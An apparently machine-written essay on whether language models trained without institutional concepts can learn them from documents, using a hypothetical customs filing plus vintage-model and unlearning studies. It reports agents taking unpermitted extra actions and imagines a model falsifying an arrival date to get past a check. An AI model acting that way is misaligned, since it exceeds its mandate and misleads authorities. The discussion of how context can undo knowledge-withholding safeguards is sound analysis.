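An ordinary model has no more standing to sign a document than a domain-restricted one, so a tester should not treat the inability to sign as evidence of a missing concept. The concept of authority matters for recognising that limit. A model without it may treat the signature box as another empty field and type in the manager's name to match the label. A model with it would stop and find out who can sign. Ordinary models are not always this careful. Sierra describes agents that do what the customer asked and then take a further action without permission,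 such as filing a fraud dispute along with an order for a new card.

### The roller at the port

Suppose the roller reaches the port on day 6. The form is due by day 16, and the laboratory needs the roller by day 21.

On day 7 the broker asks for a power of attorney, a document in which the laboratory authorises the broker to act for it. The model correctly tells the manager that the broker wants a signature, but it puts the request at the end of a list of routine papers and does not say that the broker can file nothing until she signs. She signs on day 12. The model had information about both the form and the authorisation but mistakenly treated them as separate tasks.

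The form also asks what the roller is made of. The manufacturer has described it as at least 99% alumina and promises an exact analysis by day 18. The model waits for the analysis, because in materials science a better figure is usually worth waiting for and the roller will be the same on day 18 as on day 16. A clerk would probably have filed on time with the figure she had, because passing a deadline can change what the laboratory owes or is allowed to do even if the roller stays the same.

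The model could now make things worse by entering a false date. Suppose the broker's website rejects arrival dates more than ten days old. A model that mistakes this for a formatting problem might change the date from day 6 to day 8, and the website would accept the form. The laboratory would then have made a false statement to customs, which is likely to be more serious than a late one. A clerk would give the true date and ask the broker what to do about the delay.

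The model has also entered 6903.20, because alumina is a refractory ceramic. On day 19 an officer holds the shipment and asks why the laboratory did not declare the roller as a furnace part. The model summarises the question accurately, then replies with the analysis it waited for, which gives a purity of 99.7%, although nobody had disputed the purity. The officer needs to know whether the roller is made for a particular furnace, which the model could have answered from the drawings.

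Changing the code to 8514.90 may not be enough if the model gives the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from Magesh and colleagues, whose study of legal research software separates whether an answer is correct from whether the cited authority supports it. A tariff code can be right by accident, and an officer who reads the explanation may notice that it doesn't support the code.

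With two days left, a clerk would consider what the officer is likely to do next. If arguing over the code would take weeks, she might accept the officer's view, pay any difference and find out whether the laboratory can object later. She would also consider whether doing so would commit the laboratory to the same code for its next roller. The model has no basis for weighing these consequences if it treats the officer's question as a request for data.

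In a worse case, no officer writes. The port's website shows "pending" both for a form that is waiting its turn and for one with a missing page. A model can detect the problem only if it has a rough estimate of how long customs takes, which the archive may not contain.

### Help from people, brokers and other models

The laboratory could have avoided most of this by sending the broker the drawings when it ordered the roller. The broker would probably have chosen the code, asked for the power of attorney before the roller left Germany, and filed on time. The roller would then have arrived on time even if the model had never opened the tariff schedule.

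The broker, in turn, may not know whether the roller fits other furnaces or how long the laboratory can run without it. He can get this information from the materials model, so their joint success would depend on both. To find out how much the model contributes, a tester could replace it with a simple program that forwards every message between the manager and the broker. If the broker gets 90% of shipments through with the model and 85% with the program, the model has added only five points. If he gets 40% through with the program, the model's contribution is important, even if it never learns the concept of a duty.

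A manager's approval helps less than it seems to, because it supplies the legal authority that the model lacks but not the understanding. In the shop test, the simulated customer approved the exchange of a single item without knowing that the agent could make only one exchange. Similarly, the laboratory's manager could have full legal power to approve a declaration and not know that the code is wrong.

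Another model could act as the gatekeeper and explain the documents, provided the materials model asks for help when it needs it. The materials model would need some knowledge of customs to ask "Which code applies to this roller?" It could ask "What should I do next?" with almost none, but a helper that answers that question at every step is effectively doing the errand itself. A tester should therefore record the questions as well as the outcome.

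The way engineers design the agent can also help. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares agents that use the same model and tools but have no procedure, a written procedure or a procedure in program code. With a written procedure, the model still has to interpret each instruction. Code can do some of that interpretation for the model, especially if the code also limits which actions the agent can take at each step.

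For Zhang and colleagues' tariff system, engineers divided the task into six fixed stages and sorted the tariff's notes in advance into those that include goods, those that exclude them and those that set priorities. A fairly small model using this system chose the same six-digit code as a leading model for 77.4% of products. Both models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the codes were correct, but it suggests that a good part of the skill is in the system's design. Several of the researchers work for China's customs administration. If a domain-restricted model did well in such a system, much of its success would be due to their work.

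People rarely do this work alone either. For each product in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, two experts chose a code, and a senior expert decided when they disagreed. The experts could also consult an official database of rulings. It would be unfair to compare a model that has no help with an organisation.

The help a tester should allow depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether the model can use institutional documents on its own, the tester has to remove the helpers or have them answer only the questions the model asks. Developers who withhold institutional knowledge as a safeguard need to test the model with every helper it could reach, including a broker who accepts new clients by email.

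## Whether reading can supply the missing concepts

If the laboratory removes the broker and every other helper, the materials model can still prepare for the customs form by first reading something easier, such as a school textbook on trade. A library that holds tariff schedules probably holds these textbooks too. There are arguments both for and against the view that reading can give the model the concepts it lacks.

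### Two arguments about reading

The blocking argument has three premises:

1. To use an institutional document, a reader needs background concepts such as debt and authority.
2. The domain-restricted model lacks these concepts.
3. People write institutional documents for readers who have the concepts, so they leave out the explanation.

If all three are true, putting the documents in the model's context will not enable the model to use them. The bootstrapping argument has the opposite conclusion:

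1. People also write introductions, in which they explain institutional concepts in simpler terms.
2. The model already understands some of those terms.
3. Each concept the model learns makes the next one easier to learn.

A capable model could then start from very little and work its way up to the tariff.

All six premises could be true at once, because the arguments are about different documents. The laboratory's archive has a schedule, a form, a broker's terms and a ruling, none of which is introductory. Bootstrapping needs a larger library that includes introductory texts, and a model that looks for them. But a model that has not noticed that customs is relevant has no reason to open a textbook on trade.

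A reader does not always need the concepts to use a document. A model can copy a rate from a schedule, or apply a rule by treating the nouns as symbols, without knowing what a debt is. It needs the concepts much more for questions about what the document leaves out, such as who has to pay. The assumption that the model lacks the concepts is also an idealisation, because technical writing contains fragments of them. These could be enough for the model to start reading a textbook, though perhaps not to understand a ruling.

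Lawmakers explain some of their terms, often in a list at the start of a statute, but these definitions usually narrow a concept the reader already has. From "Importer includes any person who holds the goods on arrival", a reader can learn who counts as an importer, but not what importers have to do.

A less obvious weakness of introductions is that they leave out what their readers already know from experience. In a picture book about a shop, a girl might give the baker a coin for a loaf. The words are simple, but a child who reads them has been in a shop and knows what happens to people who leave without paying. A materials model would infer that the coin and the loaf change places, like ions in a water softener. It might not infer that the baker no longer has any say over the loaf. Books for small children probably rely on experience more than books for law students do, so the best introduction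 for the model may be a fairly advanced one that spells out what people learn in early childhood.

Cohen and Levinthal's work on firms supports the idea that each concept makes the next one easier. Whether learning speeds up enough is another matter. Suppose the model starts with 10 useful concepts and each one it understands makes, on average, half of another one intelligible. It learns 5 more, then 2.5, and so on, and gets stuck at a total of

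$$\frac{10}{1-0.5} = 20$$

If each concept let the model learn 1.2 others, every round would add more than the last, and the model would keep learning until it ran out of books. Concepts are not interchangeable units, but the example shows how a slightly better reader or a slightly better library could make a very large difference. It also shows how the two arguments could each be right about a different model.

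Mistakes can spread in the same way. If the model first learns "owner" to mean whoever is holding the thing, it will then misunderstand lending, theft and imports. A story in which a thief has a watch and the owner gets it back would contradict the mistake, and a good reader might notice. Exercises with answers would help more, because the model could check its understanding before moving on.

### Fodor's puzzle

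The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that anyone can learn a basic concept. He thought that learning a concept means guessing what it applies to and then testing the guess. Someone learning "owner" might guess that the owner is the person who may decide what happens to a thing. But to make that guess, the learner must already have the idea of such a person, which is more or less the concept of an owner. So the learner has found a word for a concept they already had. Fodor concluded that people must be born with a great many concepts, which most psychologists find hard to believe.

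People can build some concepts out of others, such as "customs duty" out of borders, debts and officials, so the puzzle is only about how they get the basic concepts. For institutions, the most likely problem is obligation, because a model trained on physics may have only the physical sense of "has to".

A neural network does not make an explicit guess about what "owner" means during training. Its weights change a little at a time until it can distinguish a debt from a gift, which it could not do before. If language models have concepts at all, they look like a counterexample to Fodor's account of learning.

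But reading a document in its context does not change a model's weights. The model can only combine what its weights already allow it to represent, which is close to what Fodor thought people do. His puzzle is a better objection to learning from a retrieved textbook than to learning from training data. It is still far from proving that a model can't learn a concept like obligation from a textbook, because a large network can combine its internal features in an enormous number of ways, and nobody knows whether one of those combinations would amount to that concept.

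Several statements together can narrow down the meaning of an institutional word, even though dictionaries define such words in terms of one another. The equation $x + y = 10$ has endless solutions, but adding $x - y = 2$ fixes $x$ at 6 and $y$ at 4. Similarly, one dictionary entry leaves many interpretations open, but a textbook might add that owners may sell, that a sale makes the buyer the owner, and that theft does not make the thief one. Each statement rules out some wrong interpretations of "owner".

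Solving the equations also requires knowing what addition is. The model similarly needs some concepts to start from, and it has a few, such as people, objects, places and the order of events.

### Placeholders and analogies

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey answers Fodor with a process she also calls bootstrapping. Her main example is counting. Small children can recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what most of the words mean, so at first the words are placeholders in a fixed order. Over many months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Eventually they notice that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one thing, and they extend this to all the number words they know.

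Fodor and others have objected that a child who can notice this pattern must already have the idea of "one more", so the child has not gained a new concept. They may be right, but the laboratory does not need to settle this, because it only needs a model that can do something after reading that it could not do before.

A textbook on trade could supply placeholders in the same way. The model would learn that owners sell, licences expire and debts fall due, without understanding much of what this means. It would then need something familiar to serve the role that small groups of objects serve for the child. Games, laboratory protocols and computer permissions are good candidates, and all of them could appear in technical writing.

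| Familiar case | What it could teach | Where it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| In chess, a player can push a pawn backwards, but it does not count as a move. | An act can be physically possible and legally void. | Nobody amends the rules of chess during a game, but a government can change a duty while the roller is at sea. |
| A computer account may read a file but not delete it. | Authority belongs to a role, whoever is at the keyboard. | The computer blocks a forbidden action. The law usually lets it happen and reacts later. |
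| A protocol requires a technician to dry a sample before firing it. | Steps have an order and conditions. | Skipping the step cracks the sample. A missing form does nothing to the roller. |
| A ledger of heat flows has to balance. | Money that leaves one account arrives in another. | A creditor can forgive a debt, and then it is simply gone. |

Each analogy fails at a different point, so using several together would be safer than using one. The model would still have to find out where each one fails, and the textbook's author probably would not explain this because they were not expecting a reader with this background.

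Language models use analogies to describe unfamiliar things. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on Victorian texts from 1800 to 1875. The model described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung" (an overgrown lung). Grigorian and Yaghoobian regard such answers as historically plausible explanations. That may be right, but anyone who relied on this answer would learn nothing about computers.

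A model can also use the word itself as a clue to a missing concept. For *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) built a small model from Chinese texts that he selected as written before 1840, and prompted it with "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century word for a train. The model wrote that the name comes from the thing having the force of fire. This is a sensible guess about the engine, but it omits that a train transports people. An earlier version, whose training data still contained much later material, correctly identified the word as an old name for a train. Liu chose this prompt from fourteen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such guesses succeed. A materials model using the same method could conclude that a bonded warehouse is a building held together with adhesive, when it is a building where imported goods are stored before duty is paid.

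Neither model was given a text describing the unfamiliar thing, so the examples show what a model might start with, but not how well it would correct itself while reading.

### Knowledge that returns through the context

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made a related argument in 2024 about unlearning, in which developers remove knowledge from a trained model. If someone supplies the removed information in the context, the model can behave as though it had never lost it. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and conclude that even perfect unlearning would not control what a model can do, and that developers would also have to filter content while the model is in use.

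The argument assumes that the model keeps what it needs to understand the information. The open-book result with filtered biology models fits the argument well because those models still had the basic concepts of biology. Reading could certainly supply a missing duty rate. But if a model has no concept of obligation, the context would have to include an entire course of instruction, and the argument does not establish how long that course would have to be or whether the model could follow it.

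The two arguments also must meet different standards. A developer who relies on missing concepts as a safeguard needs the blocking argument to hold for every document the model might find, because one successful course of reading would defeat it. A laboratory that wants its rollers on time needs bootstrapping to work nearly always, so a model that manages it one time in five would be too unreliable for the laboratory but would still defeat the developer's safeguard.

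### Python for a model from 1930

Vintage language models, which are trained only on text from before a cut-off date, come closest to a test of bootstrapping. Owain Evans, the researcher who introduced the term, suggested in *Vintage Large Language Models* training a model on text up to 2019 and testing how well it could predict the course of the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence built up. That model would already have the concept of an epidemic. But developers have since built models with much earlier cut-off dates, which lack whole fields of knowledge.

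In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe their model talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It is the largest vintage model they know of. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, with the same design and amount of computing power. To find out whether a model whose training text predates digital computers can learn to program, they tested pairs of vintage and modern models like these on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. The prompts included randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem.

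The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, although they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct solution was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions.

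It may, but 100 attempts leave a lot of room for luck. If a model gets a problem right once in every hundred tries on average, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The laboratory can send only one customs declaration for its roller.

The equivalent test would show the materials model a few completed declarations and then a blank one. The model would probably detect that the weight and country of origin change from form to form. It would be less likely to handle a roller that the manufacturer has only lent to the laboratory if none of the examples involved a loan.

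The experiment may understate how useful reading is. Levine and colleagues gave the models sample programs without explaining what a program is, and a person from 1930 would also have had trouble with that. The modern models had seen plenty of code in training and needed the examples much less, so most of the gap may reflect what they already knew. The old text was also of poor quality. In controlled tests, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of pre-1931 pages reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

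Leakage would have the opposite effect. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronisms, yet talkie can name the president of the United States in 1936 and list some New Deal laws, and it has learned details of the Second World War and the United Nations. If text about these got through the filter, a few pages about computers could have too, although the low scores suggest that there were not many.

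The bigger problem is that talkie lacks concepts of computing, not of institutions. Its training data include newspapers, patents and case law, which contain plenty of material on debts and courts. It could probably explain a consignee's duties better than the materials model could, and its trouble with Python is at most weak evidence of the trouble the materials model would have with customs.

Bootstrapping is easier for a reader who knows roughly what they don't know, but a model in talkie's position may not detect that anything is missing. David Duvenaud, one of talkie's developers, wrote in a post that appears in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* that, as far as he and his colleagues can tell, these models cannot yet work out their own cut-off date.

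### Newer vintage models

Later vintage models share the limitation, because a cut-off date does not filter out institutions, and old texts contain a great deal about law and government. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, including parliamentary debates and the proceedings of a London criminal court. Liu's Chinese corpus contains imperial court records.

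These models are also weak in general, which makes their failures hard to interpret. On the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, the model by Luo and colleagues scored 43.3% and talkie 55.8%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either, scored 77.4%. When talkie fails to learn Python from examples, the cause could be missing concepts or limited general ability. A much larger vintage model might do better even if it started out knowing no more about computers.

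The comparison with the modern twin is also imperfect. The project behind the model, talkie-lm, warns in its software notes that the two sets of training data differ in subject matter as well as date.

On questions that suit its training, talkie does better than its twin. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test written from English-language books and other documents published between 1831 and 1930. The part on knowledge and inference checks whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than several wrong ones. The basic version of talkie was right 44.0% of the time and the twin 34.1%. The web contains a good deal about the nineteenth century, so the twin can't have lacked many of the concepts. Familiarity with a kind of text therefore seems to help even a model that already has the concepts. However, the score combines questions about facts with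 questions that require reasoning from information in the prompt.

The conversational version of talkie scored only 25.1% on the same questions. Its developers had used modern Claude models during training to judge its answers and to write chats with it. Developers of a domain-restricted model would also have to choose which models to use for this training, and an ordinary model could easily pass on some of its knowledge of institutions along with its conversational style.

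Liu's audit of the cleaned training data still found at least four books that appear to date from after 1840, and later prefaces and editors' notes. None of his tests on the model itself revealed this material, so such tests may not be enough to confirm that a subject is really missing.

### Reading compared with more training

talkie can learn to program to some extent if its weights change. The developer ricdomolm, in *talkie-1930-coder*, trained it further on 100,000 records of an AI agent working on software, then tested it on 446 real programming faults. It fixed 4.48% of them, an average of 20 per run. The modern twin, after the same extra training, fixed 5.75%. The margins of error overlap, so a model from 1930 had more or less caught up with one that had learned from the web.

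Both scores are low, and two weak models can easily score alike. Still, the result differs sharply from that of the first experiment. The vintage models were far behind when given a few examples in the context, whereas talkie was close to its twin after a large amount of further training. But the tests were different and the training material was vastly larger than any set of examples, so the comparison cannot show that models learn less from material in the context than from training on the same material.

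Evidence on ordinary models supports the same conclusion. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) compares ways of teaching models programming languages with almost no training data. With the same models, training on examples worked better than putting information about the language in the context. Further training on whole code files and documentation (28.3 million tokens for one of the languages, Gleam) worked better still. The models already knew other programming languages, so they had the relevant concepts and needed only the details. If context works less well than training even in that case, it is unlikely to work better for a model that has to learn what an obligation is.

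### After the context is cleared

Suppose the materials model reads a chapter on debt and then correctly answers that the laboratory still owes the duty after its manager resigns. While the chapter is in its context, it is hard to tell whether the model has gained a concept or is just relying on the text. The difference hardly matters for this one task, but the model would have to read the chapter again for the next one.

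A larger context would postpone the problem. It could hold a textbook, the tariff and every declaration the laboratory has filed, so the model could consult them all when handling a new shipment. But the model would still have to work from the text each time, and the ordinary models that Dou and colleagues tested did worse as their inputs grew longer. Size is also a limit, since a context of a million tokens would hold less than 4% of the material on the programming language Gleam, and commerce is a bigger subject.

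Storing notes takes less work. After the first shipment, the model could write a page for later copies, explaining that the importer owes the duty to the state and that the amount doesn't depend on the quality of the roller. A later copy might find such notes easier to follow than any textbook, because the model could use its own analogies from furnaces and protocols. But the notes are still documents, and a copy that has never had the concept of a debt would have to learn it from one page, while the original had a whole book.

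Notes also preserve misunderstandings. If the model mistook the extra 10% for a correction factor and the roller arrived on time anyway, it would record that ceramic rollers need a correction of 10%, and each later copy would start with that error. The laboratory could test the notes before relying on them by giving one fresh copy the notes, another the textbook and a third neither, then asking all three about shipments unlike the first. If the copy with notes did well only on rollers from Germany, the notes would contain steps for handling those shipments but not the concept needed to handle others.

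The laboratory could make the learning permanent by training the model on the textbook and the notes. A single pass would probably do little. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, training on a news passage helped far less than having the passage in the context. Training on enough material might work, as it did to some extent for talkie and Python. But the model would then no longer be domain-restricted, which would defeat the purpose if its developers left institutions out for safety. Notes give those developers more control because they can read, correct or delete a page, which they cannot yet do with a concept in the weights.
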